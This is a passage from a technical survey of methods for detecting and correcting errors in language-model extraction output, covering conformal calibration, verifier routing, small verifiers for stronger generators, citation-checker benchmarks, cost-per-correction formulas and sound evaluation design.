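5. It selects cells from the top of the ranking until they contain the true hypothesis's list for a share 1 − α of the calibration entries.
6. For a new value, it looks up both lists. It accepts the value if only the "right" list falls in a selected cell, and otherwise flags it for correction.

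SCAPE lets the user adjust the balance between missed errors and false alarms through α, whereas a simple majority vote among the classifiers would allow only one balance. A second version, SCAPE-Hyb, adds to each list the largest gap between any layer's estimate and the average, because disagreement between layers is also a sign of error.

The theorem behind SCAPE guarantees that the system will flag a wrong value with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes the calibration entries and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely. A calibration sample from last year's invoices would not meet this assumption if suppliers have since changed their forms. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken after such a change.

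The theorem's proof in Chao and colleagues' preprint counts only the calibration entries that are wrong, whereas step 5 of the procedure counts all of them. If 94% of entries are right, the selected cells could contain the true list for 85% of all entries without containing it for any of the wrong ones. Counting only errors would make the procedure match the proof but would need more labels. Under the usual formula, guaranteeing that 85% of errors are caught requires at least six labelled errors, and guaranteeing 99% requires at least 99. ReDD calibrates on 150 random entries, which would include about nine errors at an error rate of 6%.

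The measured results suggest that this matters. Spider is a set of database questions, and GPT-5 turned its table rows into documents. Before correction, 6.2% of cells were wrong or missing. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracies and assumes that reviewers fixed every error they saw.

| Target share of errors caught | Entries reviewed | False alarms per query | Accuracy | Errors removed |
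|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% | 8 | 94.7% | 15% |
| 70% | 9.2% | 37 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 99% | 31% | 608 | 99.8% | 97% |

The system fell well short of its loosest target and slightly short of its strictest. Missing cells could explain some of the shortfall, if the generator wrote nothing there for the classifiers to read. The table also shows that human work grows quickly near perfect accuracy, since going from 97.5% to 99.8% more than triples the share of entries that people have to review.

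With the default target of 85%, the results on all five datasets were as follows:

| Dataset | Wrong or missing cells before | After SCAPE | After SCAPE-Hyb | False-alarm rate, SCAPE-Hyb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 6.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Bird | 8.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Galois | 7.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| FDA filings | 9.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Legal contracts | 18.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% | 7.2% |

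SCAPE-Hyb removed 82% to 89% of the errors, close to the target. Plain SCAPE removed only 59% of the errors in the contracts, which are far longer than the other documents. The main result, fewer than 1% of rows wrong, is better than these figures from the default setting, so reaching it probably requires a stricter setting and more review.

The classifiers also did better than asking the generator how confident it was, which left 13.7% of the contract cells wrong or missing and had a slightly higher false-alarm rate of 8.1%.

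Small differences in cell accuracy can matter a great deal to users because a single wrong cell can make a total or an average wrong. Only 11% to 20% of the database queries returned the right answer before correction, compared with 97% to 100% with SCAPE-Hyb. The loss L from one missed error is therefore high in this application, which helps justify the review.

Each query needs its own labels, with 50 entries to train the classifiers and 150 to calibrate them. That is modest for Spider, where a query involves about 1,700 rows on average, but large for the FDA filings, where a query involves about 100. A committee of stronger models can supply the training labels instead of people, which changes final accuracy by less than one point.

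### Routing among cheap verifiers

SCAPE fixes its threshold in advance. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, October 2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting its thresholds as answers arrive. The method also chooses among several cheap verifiers, since the best one may change with the subject or difficulty of the questions.

For each answer, the method picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have performed well so far for their price. It combines the verifier's score with the share of the generator's other answers to the same question that agree with this one. Each verifier has two thresholds. The method accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a costly checker that supplies the correct verdict. It also sends the checker a small random sample of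 the accepted and rejected answers, because otherwise it could not detect that a threshold was too lenient.

The user sets limits on the share of wrong answers accepted (one minus recall) and the share of right answers rejected (the false-alarm rate). Hajihashemi and Shen proved that, with a chosen probability, neither share exceeds its limit by more than a certain margin. Unlike SCAPE's guarantee, this one holds even if the questions change over time. The margin shrinks as each verifier handles more answers, so the guarantee is weak for short runs.

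In the main test, the cheap verifiers were Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, at prices of 0.1 and 0.2 per answer. The costly checker had a price of 1, and both limits were 20%. The results on competition maths problems were:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost per answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter verifier | 76.6% | 8.5% | 0.371 | 67.8% |
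| 3-billion-parameter verifier | 58.5% | 8.1% | 0.343 | 69.8% |
| Routing between them | 16.5% | 19.2% | 0.308 | 73.3% |

Routing cost about 70% less than sending every answer to the more expensive verifier, and it was the only method that stayed within both limits. It also did better than either verifier alone on the other three datasets. On the maths problems, it used the cheaper verifier for about 55% of easy questions and 19% of hard ones.

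The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from routing. The verifiers' own scores were poor, averaging about 0.83 even for wrong answers, and the agreement between answers supplied much of the missing information. Computing that agreement takes five answers per question, and the table excludes the cost of generating them. An extraction system that generates one answer per document would have to pay for four more.

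### A second pass by a large model

The simplest alternative to a detector is to have a large model check everything. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* did this for contract fields with a grading model, whose values matched the reference 80.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% for the extractor's values. On hard cases, the rates were 76.6% and 61.1%.

The grader agreed with the extractor on 86.3% of values and changed the other 13.7%, for a net gain of 7.2 points. If each value is scored as either right or wrong, the grader fixed between 7.2% and about 10.5% of all values and broke at most 3.3%. Its break rate was therefore below 5%, far lower than that of GPT-4o with ErrorLLM's flags. A likely reason is that nobody had told the grader that a particular value was wrong.

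Retrying when the system had failed to find some fields helped less, raising F1 from 0.80 to 0.81 with one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 with another.

In a full second pass, the grader reads about 14 fields for each net correction. A detector could reduce that number. With the 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate used in earlier illustrations, it would send 29% of fields to the grader at this extractor's error rate, and 11% if only 2% of fields were wrong. It would also miss some errors that a full pass would have corrected. The study didn't test this combination. A full second pass seems most useful when errors are common and the grader rarely replaces a correct value with a wrong one.

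### The cost per corrected error

A full comparison has to include four kinds of cost: training the detector, running it, extra calls to large models, and human review. Let T be the cost of training and labels, N the number of items the detector will check before it needs retraining, and k the price of one detector call. R now covers everything spent on a flag, both model calls and human time. Then

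cost per corrected error = (T/N + k + [er + (1 − e)f]R) / (erc − (1 − e)fd)

If the corrector never spoils a right item, this simplifies to

(T/N + k)/(erc) + R/(pc)

where p is the detector's precision. The first term is the cost of finding an error and the second is the cost of fixing it. Precision affects only the second term, which usually dominates when people do the checking.

The table below applies the formula to 100,000 items with an error rate of 5%, again with invented figures. The detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It costs $1,000 to train, somewhat more than OmitEHR's labels cost, and $5 to run. A human reviewer charges $1 per item and fixes 90% of errors without introducing new ones. A large-model call costs $0.01. When the generator retries items, it fixes half of the errors and makes 5% of the correct values wrong. When a large model checks flags before a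 person sees them, it keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 80% of the false ones.

| Design | Detector | Large-model calls | Human review | Net errors corrected | Cost per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator retries every item | – | $1,000 | – | −2,250 | – |
| Generator retries flagged items | $1,005 | $135 | – | 1,525 | $0.75 |
| Large model checks flags, then a person | $1,005 | $135 | $5,500 | 3,240 | $2.05 |
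| Person reviews every flag | $1,005 | – | $13,500 | 3,600 | $4.03 |
| Person reviews every item | – | – | $100,000 | 4,500 | $22.22 |

Retrying every item makes the data worse, because there are 19 correct items for every error and a retry can turn a correct item into a wrong one. Retrying only the flagged items with the same generator improves the data.

Designs should be compared by the cost of each additional correction, not by the lowest cost per corrected error, because the cheapest option also leaves the most errors uncorrected. Moving from retries to the two-stage design corrects 1,715 more errors for $5,500, or $3.21 each. Having a person review every flag instead corrects another 360 at about $22 each, and reviewing every item corrects 900 more at about $95 each. A firm that loses $10 from each error should therefore choose the two-stage design, and one that loses $50 should have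 a person review every flag.

Training costs matter mainly in small projects. In a single batch of 1,000 items, a person reviewing every flag from the detector would correct 36 errors, and training alone would add about $28 to the cost of each correction. Reviewing all 1,000 items by hand would cost less in total and correct 45 errors.

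## Small detectors with stronger generators

A detector may need retraining when the generator changes. A better generator makes errors rarer, which lowers the detector's precision, and the detector may also become less accurate.

A small detector may be able to catch a stronger generator's errors because checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it. For example, multiplying two large primes to check a factorization is much easier than recovering them from their product. In extraction, the detector needs only the part of the source that bears on the item it is checking, however capable the generator is. The advantage is smaller for missing items, because looking for them means rereading the whole source. But a stronger generator may stop making obvious errors first, leaving those that look right.

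### How errors change as generators improve

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each also acted as a verifier, reasoning about an answer before calling it correct or incorrect. The verifiers were prompted, not fine-tuned, and didn't receive the true answers.

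The researchers measured recall only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, to compare the generators fairly. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Recall also fell with stronger generators in the other two subjects and for nearly all the verifiers, and the trend held for a verifier of 235 billion parameters and for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

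False alarms became rarer as generators improved, so part of the fall in recall may come from verifiers accepting nearly everything a strong generator writes. A detector that gives scores could partly compensate by lowering its threshold for flagging errors. These verifiers gave only yes-or-no answers, so the experiment can't show how much recall that would restore.

Stronger generators also made fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or giving no final answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, contradicted itself when asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The verifier rejected this answer. Strong generators more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently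 to a wrong result.

In extraction, the equivalent of a consistent but wrong argument might be a plausible value inferred from a real event, such as the founding year of 2014 in the Marlow list. A detector that reads the notice can still find that nothing in it supports that year. Recall may therefore fall less in extraction than in mathematics, but this experiment didn't test that.

Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer if their own is wrong. In one group of hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained such a mistake. A small detector could have the same trouble with values it couldn't have extracted itself, such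 as a total that requires adding up a table.

### What a larger verifier adds

Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in proportion to problem-solving ability. On one set of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had about 70% balanced accuracy. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly as many as Qwen3-32B but was about 10 points less accurate as a verifier.

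Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers to filter out wrong answers. As the generator improved, both verifiers missed more of its errors, so the difference between them shrank. With the strongest generator tested, neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

### Old detectors with new generators

Fine-tuning might make a detector more dependent on the errors it was trained on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained each on olympiad-style maths answers from older generators, which were right 17% to 26% of the time, then tested it on answers from newer generators, which were right 42% to 50% of the time.

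The trained models, or judges, had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same generator. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly when shown the answers in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results on questions that weren't in the training data.

| Judge | Trained on old, tested on old | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained on new, tested on new | Not fine-tuned, tested on new |
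|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 27.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 29.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 38.0% |

Every judge lost three to six points of accuracy on the newer generators. Judges trained on new answers did better than the models without fine-tuning, but the old judges still had 76% to 87% of that advantage. An outdated detector can therefore remain useful for a while.

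Training on new answers brought accuracy back to about its original level or higher, so the newer generators' errors were evidently not much harder to recognise for a judge trained on similar ones. This is more encouraging than the drop in recall that Zhou and colleagues measured, but the task was different. The judge was given pairs in which one answer was wrong, so it didn't need a threshold and couldn't raise a false alarm on a pair of correct answers.

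The judges trained on new answers also worked well on old generators, scoring at most three points below the old judges. A team that uses several generators could therefore train one detector on the strongest. A less expensive option is to continue training the old judge on new answers. Singh and colleagues consider this a good compromise, but on new questions its gains ranged from none to about half of those from training from scratch on new answers.

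Accuracy dropped more with new questions than with new generators. The Mistral-24B judge trained on new answers scored 81% on fresh answers to questions from its training data, but 71% on questions it hadn't seen. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that depends more on knowledge, switching to newer generators lowered accuracy by about one point. None of the generators is more recent than early 2025, so it is unknown how much accuracy would drop with current ones.

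### One trained verifier with seven generators

The task in *SAFE* is closer to extraction. The generator answers questions that require facts from several of ten passages. It writes one step at a time, and each step should be a single relation that the passages support. A fine-tuned verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 11,500 labelled steps, checks each one. If it finds an error, it names the type, explains the problem and suggests a correction. The generator then revises the step, with up to three retries.

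The table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions. The last column is the net reduction in wrong answers compared with no checking.

| Generator | No checking | Generator checks itself | Trained verifier | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 29% |
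| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.0% | 82.7% | 88.0% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.0% | 25% |

The verifier's gain fell from almost 19 points with the weakest generator to about three points with the two strongest. A stronger generator leaves fewer errors to correct, but the verifier also removed a smaller share of them. ErrorLLM's gain on database queries also shrank when it checked a stronger system.

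The results for the last two generators are uncertain because each was tested on only 300 questions, where a three-point gain is about nine answers. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 80% with the verifier.

Fine-tuning the detector mattered more than its size here. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by three points when it checked its own steps, but rose by almost six when a fine-tuned version of the same model checked them.

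These gains overstate what error detection alone would achieve, because the verifier's suggested corrections also contributed. In tests with three of the generators, a verifier that explained errors without suggesting corrections produced 49% to 65% of the full gain. With the full verifier, the five smaller generators all finished between 84% and 86%, although they had started up to 14 points apart. This suggests that the verifier was supplying some of the reasoning. A strong generator has less to gain from an 8-billion-parameter model's suggestions.

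### Small models checking difficult proofs

A small model may sometimes be able to find an error but not do so reliably. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models were prompted, not fine-tuned, and are small only by comparison with frontier models. All six models checked proofs that language models had written for olympiad-level problems, and human experts had graded the same proofs.

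Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the open models' miss rate on flawed proofs was 13 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while their false-alarm rates differed by only about one point. The open models were also less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Some missed errors because they repeated the proof's faulty reasoning, and others because they filled a gap in the argument themselves and then accepted the proof.

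The researchers had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One of the prompts uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by having it try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs. The model found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of 12 prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

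This result shows what the model can detect under favourable conditions. The search used the same 140 proofs. Another language model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified the errors in them, and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether its own answers matched. The prompts also raised many false alarms. One rejected 37.3% of correct proofs, so flagging every proof that any of the 12 prompts rejected would flag at least that share of them.

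Naik and colleagues then searched for a combination that would also accept correct proofs. The final version calls the model 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls judge it correct. With GPT-OSS-120B, it rejected 14% of correct proofs and accepted 14% of flawed ones. On one of the three datasets, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

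Using a variety of prompts was more accurate than running the best single prompt 12 times or merging all the instructions into one prompt. But even the final version would have a precision of only about 41% if 10% of proofs were flawed, and it needs 12 model calls per proof. Fine-tuning might teach a small model to make these checks in a single pass, though this study didn't test that.

### Compressing many verifiers into one

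Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) compressed a group of verifiers into a small model in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, combines up to 33 verifiers of 7 to 72 billion parameters. It gives more weight to reliable verifiers and needs very few labelled answers to estimate which those are.

Weaver first turns each verifier's scores into votes for or against an answer. Let π be the share of answers that are right, aᵢ the chance that verifier i approves a right answer, and bᵢ the chance that it approves a wrong one. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, the share of answers that verifiers i and j both approve is

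π aᵢaⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢbⱼ

Weaver can observe this share without knowing which answers are right, and it estimates π from labels for about 1% of the questions. With 33 verifiers, there are 528 pairs and only 66 unknown values of a and b, so it looks for the values that best fit all the pairs. It then combines the votes on each answer:

odds of being right = π/(1 − π) × the product of aᵢ/bᵢ for approvals × the product of (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − bᵢ) for rejections

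Real verifiers share some mistakes, which is partly why adding more of them brought smaller and smaller gains.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering maths, science and general knowledge. A single answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and choosing the most common answer raised this to 72.2%. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, close to the 91.9% that a perfect selector would have achieved.

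Running so many verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, which has 396 million parameters, to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and answer. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. It added 0.57% to the computation used to generate the answers.

A model about 180 times smaller than the generator can usefully judge its answers, at least on a familiar task. The small model was trained and tested on different parts of the same data, so it may need retraining for each new task. It chose among 100 answers, a task that doesn't require a threshold for flagging errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not test it on answers from a newer generator.

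Weaver's results with two generators offer some indirect evidence. Weaver beat choosing the most common answer by 12.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 16 points with the 70-billion-parameter one. The gain from verification didn't shrink with the better generator, but Weaver also used larger verifiers with it.

### A large checker over a small generator

Designers can also reverse the roles and have a large model check a small model's output, since a weak generator's errors are easier to detect. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

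They also measured the savings on the same problems:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | – | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, checked by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

The combination was about as accurate as GPT-4o alone and used 2.5 times fewer GPT-4o tokens. However, the small model was already within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on these problems, so the checker had little to fix. The accuracy figure is also an average over the accepted answers among 64 attempts, so a system that makes one attempt would need another way to replace rejected answers.

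The savings would probably be smaller in extraction. The 193 tokens appear to cover only what GPT-4o wrote, since the answers it read averaged 551 tokens. In extraction, a large checker also has to read the source, which is often much longer than the output. Suppose a contract has 5,000 tokens, the extracted list has 300 and the checker's verdict has 50, and that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. Extraction by the large model then costs as much as reading 6,500 tokens, and checking costs as much as reading 5,550, a saving of only 15% before the small extractor's cost. A checker that reads only the relevant passages would save more, but it could miss items the extractor left out.

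The small model's omissions are a particular problem if the large model can only reject its proposals. *Double-Checker* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used this design, with few labelled examples, to find names and other entities in text. A small model proposed spans of text, and a large one removed those that didn't belong to the target domain. The combination improved on two earlier methods.

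Another option is to divide the fields between the models. *Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora* (2026) describes a system that compares a small model's values with a large model's, field by field. The small model handles the fields where it agrees with the large one often enough, and the large model handles the rest. For a company database, the small model might extract employee numbers while the large one extracts planned sites. The two models may agree on a wrong value, so a team would still need some human labels to measure accuracy.

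## How detector and generator pairs are tested

A detector's published scores rarely predict how it will perform with a different generator on different documents, so a team has to test its own detector and generator together.

### Running a test

A sound test takes five steps:

1. Fix the versions of the generator, detector and corrector, along with their prompts and the detector's threshold.
2. Run the generator on a random sample of real documents and keep every output.
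3. Have people label the errors without seeing the detector's flags.
4. Run the detector and count caught errors, missed errors, false alarms and correct passes.
5. Let the corrector act on the flags, then compare the final output with the generator's original output, item by item.

The first step matters because hosted models can change while their names stay the same. *HALLMARK*, the benchmark for citation checkers, reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 from May and September 2026, with the same prompt, data and settings. The share of bad citations the model caught rose from 75% to 91%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 15%. A small detector that the team runs itself won't change this way, but a hosted generator or corrector might. The threshold should come from separate data, because one chosen on the test data will look better than it is.

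The test sample needs natural errors, meaning ones the model was not asked to make. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned detectors had an F1 of 99.6% on errors that a model made on request, but only 66% to 69% on two sets of natural errors. Errors were also rarer in the natural sets, but that alone would have lowered such an accurate detector's F1 by less than a percentage point.

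Errors also need to occur at their natural rate. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built a benchmark with natural errors, but they chose questions that a large model seemed likely to get wrong, and 35% of the answers are faulty. A team that selects its sample this way has to record each output's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it.

Labellers shouldn't see the detector's flags, because people tend to accept suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community meetings. People who saw a language model's suggestions saved no time but often adopted them, and the model scored higher against their labels than against labels from people who worked unaided. This bias is probably weaker when labellers check facts than when they assign themes, but it could still make a detector look better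 than it is.

The numbers of fixed and broken items in the last step can also be used to estimate the uncertainty of the gain. If the corrector fixes b items and breaks s, the net gain is b − s, with a standard error of about √(b + s). If it fixes 40 of 1,000 items and breaks 25, the gain is 1.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points. The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten errors from one badly scanned document provide little more information than one error, so in that case the unit of analysis should be the document.

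A test should also count failed runs separately. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) studied a system that rewrites a model's solution as a series of steps, has language models check them, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. In 90 attempts at competition maths problems, it certified 19 answers, declined two and failed to finish 69 times. The 69 unfinished attempts should not be counted as detected errors, because the checkers made no decision in them.

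### Why balanced test sets mislead

Many test sets contain about as many wrong outputs as right ones, which can make a useless detector look good. In HALLMARK's main public set, 54% of the citations are bad, so flagging every citation gives an F1 of 70%. The last column below shows how precise the flags would be if only 2% of citations were bad.

| Citation checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 on the test set | Precision at a 2% error rate |
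|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 63% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 89% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 73% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 94% | 70% | 2% |
| *Flag everything* | 100% | 100% | 70% | 2% |

Qwen3-4B has a higher F1 score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it flags 96% of all citations. If 2% of citations were wrong, its flags would be hardly better than random ones, and Gemini's would be correct about eight times as often. Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters did no better than the 4-billion version. All of these models were prompted, not fine-tuned, so a small fine-tuned model could still be a good checker.

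Accuracy has the same weakness. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate is 90% accurate at any error rate, but if 2% of outputs are wrong, only 16% of its flags are right.

AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Consider two invented detectors. The first scores half of the errors above every correct item and can't tell the other half from correct items. The second scores half of the correct items below every error and can't tell the other half from errors. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. At a 2% error rate, the first can catch half of the errors with no false alarms, while the second can't exceed 4% precision at any threshold.

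In practice, the error rate can greatly affect precision. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one event detector on three pools of candidates and used an official index to identify the real events. Precision averaged 95.5% in the two pools where real events were common and was 18.3% in the third. Precision calculated from each pool's share of real events, using the earlier formula, was within 3.3% of the measured values.

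Balanced accuracy works well for choosing a detector to compare the error rates of different generators, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for this purpose. If a generator's error rate is e, and the detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f, the detector flags a share er + (1 − e)f of outputs, which equals f + e(r − f). The difference between two generators' flag rates is therefore r − f times the difference between their error rates, and balanced accuracy rises and falls with r − f. Precision depends on r/f instead, so a detector with 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate might rank generators well but be a poor guide to which outputs need correction.

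### Choosing among citation checkers

*HALLMARK* reports recall and the false-alarm rate separately, so readers can tell cautious checkers, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, from aggressive ones, such as DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Opus 4.7 has almost the same recall as DeepSeek-V3.2 but less than a quarter of its false-alarm rate.

The hardest fake citations to detect are those that list a real paper with another paper's authors and those that change a word or two of a real title. The median model caught 52% of one kind and 67% of the other, compared with at least 81% of every other main type. The pattern was similar in 341 citations written by ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caught 96% of the invented papers but at most a quarter of the real papers with wrong authors, although there were only 12 of those. Most of these models could use only what they had learned in training. An extraction detector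 can compare a slightly wrong value with the source, so it may catch such errors more easily.

A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based tool looked up each citation in bibliographic databases and passed the uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system caught 99% of the bad citations with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, which would give a precision of about 35% if 2% of citations were bad. But the researchers had developed the tool alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so they treat the result as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking. The same caution applies to a detector trained and tested on errors from the same list.

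The ranking also depends on whether a real paper cited with wrong details counts as a fake. If it doesn't, the rule-based tool alone beats the two-stage system.

HALLMARK's advice on when to use each kind of checker depends on the error rate and the cost of a miss:

- When bad citations are rare and reviewers have little time, choose a checker with a low false-alarm rate and acceptable recall.
- When bad citations are common, as they may be in an unchecked draft, give recall more weight.
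- When a missed fake costs far more than an extra check, or when a later human review will remove the false alarms, choose high recall even if many flags are wrong.

In every case, a person should check the flag before acting on it, because it amounts to an accusation against a named author.

### Which comparisons to include

Higher accuracy after correction doesn't prove that the detector helped, because the corrector might have done as well without it. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 items, of which 100 are wrong. The detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The corrector fixes half of the wrong items it receives and introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones.

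| Arrangement | Items sent to the corrector | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No detector, no correction | 0 | 0 |
| Random flags | 170 | +0.1 points |
| Correct every item | 1,000 | +0.5 points |
| Detector | 170 | +3.6 points |
| Oracle detector | 100 | +5.0 points |

Random flags use the corrector as often as the detector does, so the difference between those two rows measures the value of choosing the right items. The oracle row shows that a better detector could add at most about 1.5 points. A perfect corrector would add 4.5 points with the existing detector, so this team should work on the corrector first. Tyen and colleagues' simulated detectors cover the range between random and perfect flags.

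In another comparison, the generator checks its own output, using the same source and instructions as the detector. The generator must not have access to the true answers, even to decide when to stop. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, notes that many reported gains from self-correction came from such access. The test should also record how often the self-check finds a problem. In Mirzaei's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters judged all its answers correct, so it never tried again.

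Another useful baseline is majority voting, which spends the same money on more samples from the generator and keeps the most common answer. Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each of 300 maths questions and used random subsets of them to plot accuracy against the number of tokens generated, so that each method could be compared with voting at the same number of tokens. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods were reliably worse in ten, and in all ten the model inspected its own output. None of the methods used a trained detector, and Mirzaei cites earlier work in which trained verifiers did beat majority voting.

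Even a fine-tuned verifier can be less efficient than majority voting. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested one that wrote out its reasoning and checked each maths solution 32 times. It needed eight times as much computing as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. A small classifier that reads each output once needs far less computing, so it has a better chance of beating majority voting when both use the same amount.

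If a system withholds some answers, it also has to be compared with other methods at equal coverage. On science questions, Gupta and colleagues' system certified answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. The researchers compared it with taking eight samples per question, which used about as many output tokens. When they kept the 35% of questions on which the samples agreed most, 82.9% of the answers were right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so 100 questions weren't enough to show which method was better.

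### Separating detection from repair

Oracle information can also show which stage of a system causes the most failures. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) used it this way with clinical notes, some of which contained an error that medically trained annotators had inserted. GPT-4.1 had to decide whether each note contained an error, find the wrong sentence and correct it.

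GPT-4.1 gave the right answer about the location for 70.4% of the 925 notes, and for 79.0% when the researchers ran it only on the 475 notes known to contain an error. This understates the difference, because the first figure includes notes where the right answer was that nothing was wrong. The published results for each type of error allow a comparison on the same 475 notes. GPT-4.1 found the sentence containing the error in 296 of them (62%) in the full test and 375 (79%) in the restricted one. Deciding whether there was an error therefore accounted for 79 of the 179 failures in the full test, and locating the error accounted for the other 100.

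In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-4.1 which sentence was wrong. Its correction score, which averages three measures of similarity to a reference correction, rose from 0.671 to 0.722. This increase probably understates the benefit of perfect detection, because the researchers scored only notes that had both a reference correction and one from the model. Missed errors and false alarms on correct notes therefore didn't lower the original score.

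The correction score also doesn't measure the share of errors that were fixed, because a valid correction can be worded quite differently from the reference. One doctor judged whether notes contained errors more accurately than any of the models, but had a correction score of only 0.45, compared with 0.71 for a second doctor. Wording may explain some of that difference.

### Deciding whether two items match

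Extraction tests have a similar problem when they compare items with an answer key. Exact matching is simple and repeatable, but it counts a paraphrase as an error. If the key for the Marlow notice has "pressure sensors" and the generator writes "sensors for measuring pressure", exact matching records one redundant item and one missing item. A detector that rightly leaves the entry alone is then scored as having missed an error.

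Rules can convert dates, numbers and units to a standard form before the comparison, which leaves mainly free text to judge. Each item in the key should match only one item in the output, or a duplicate would count as correct.

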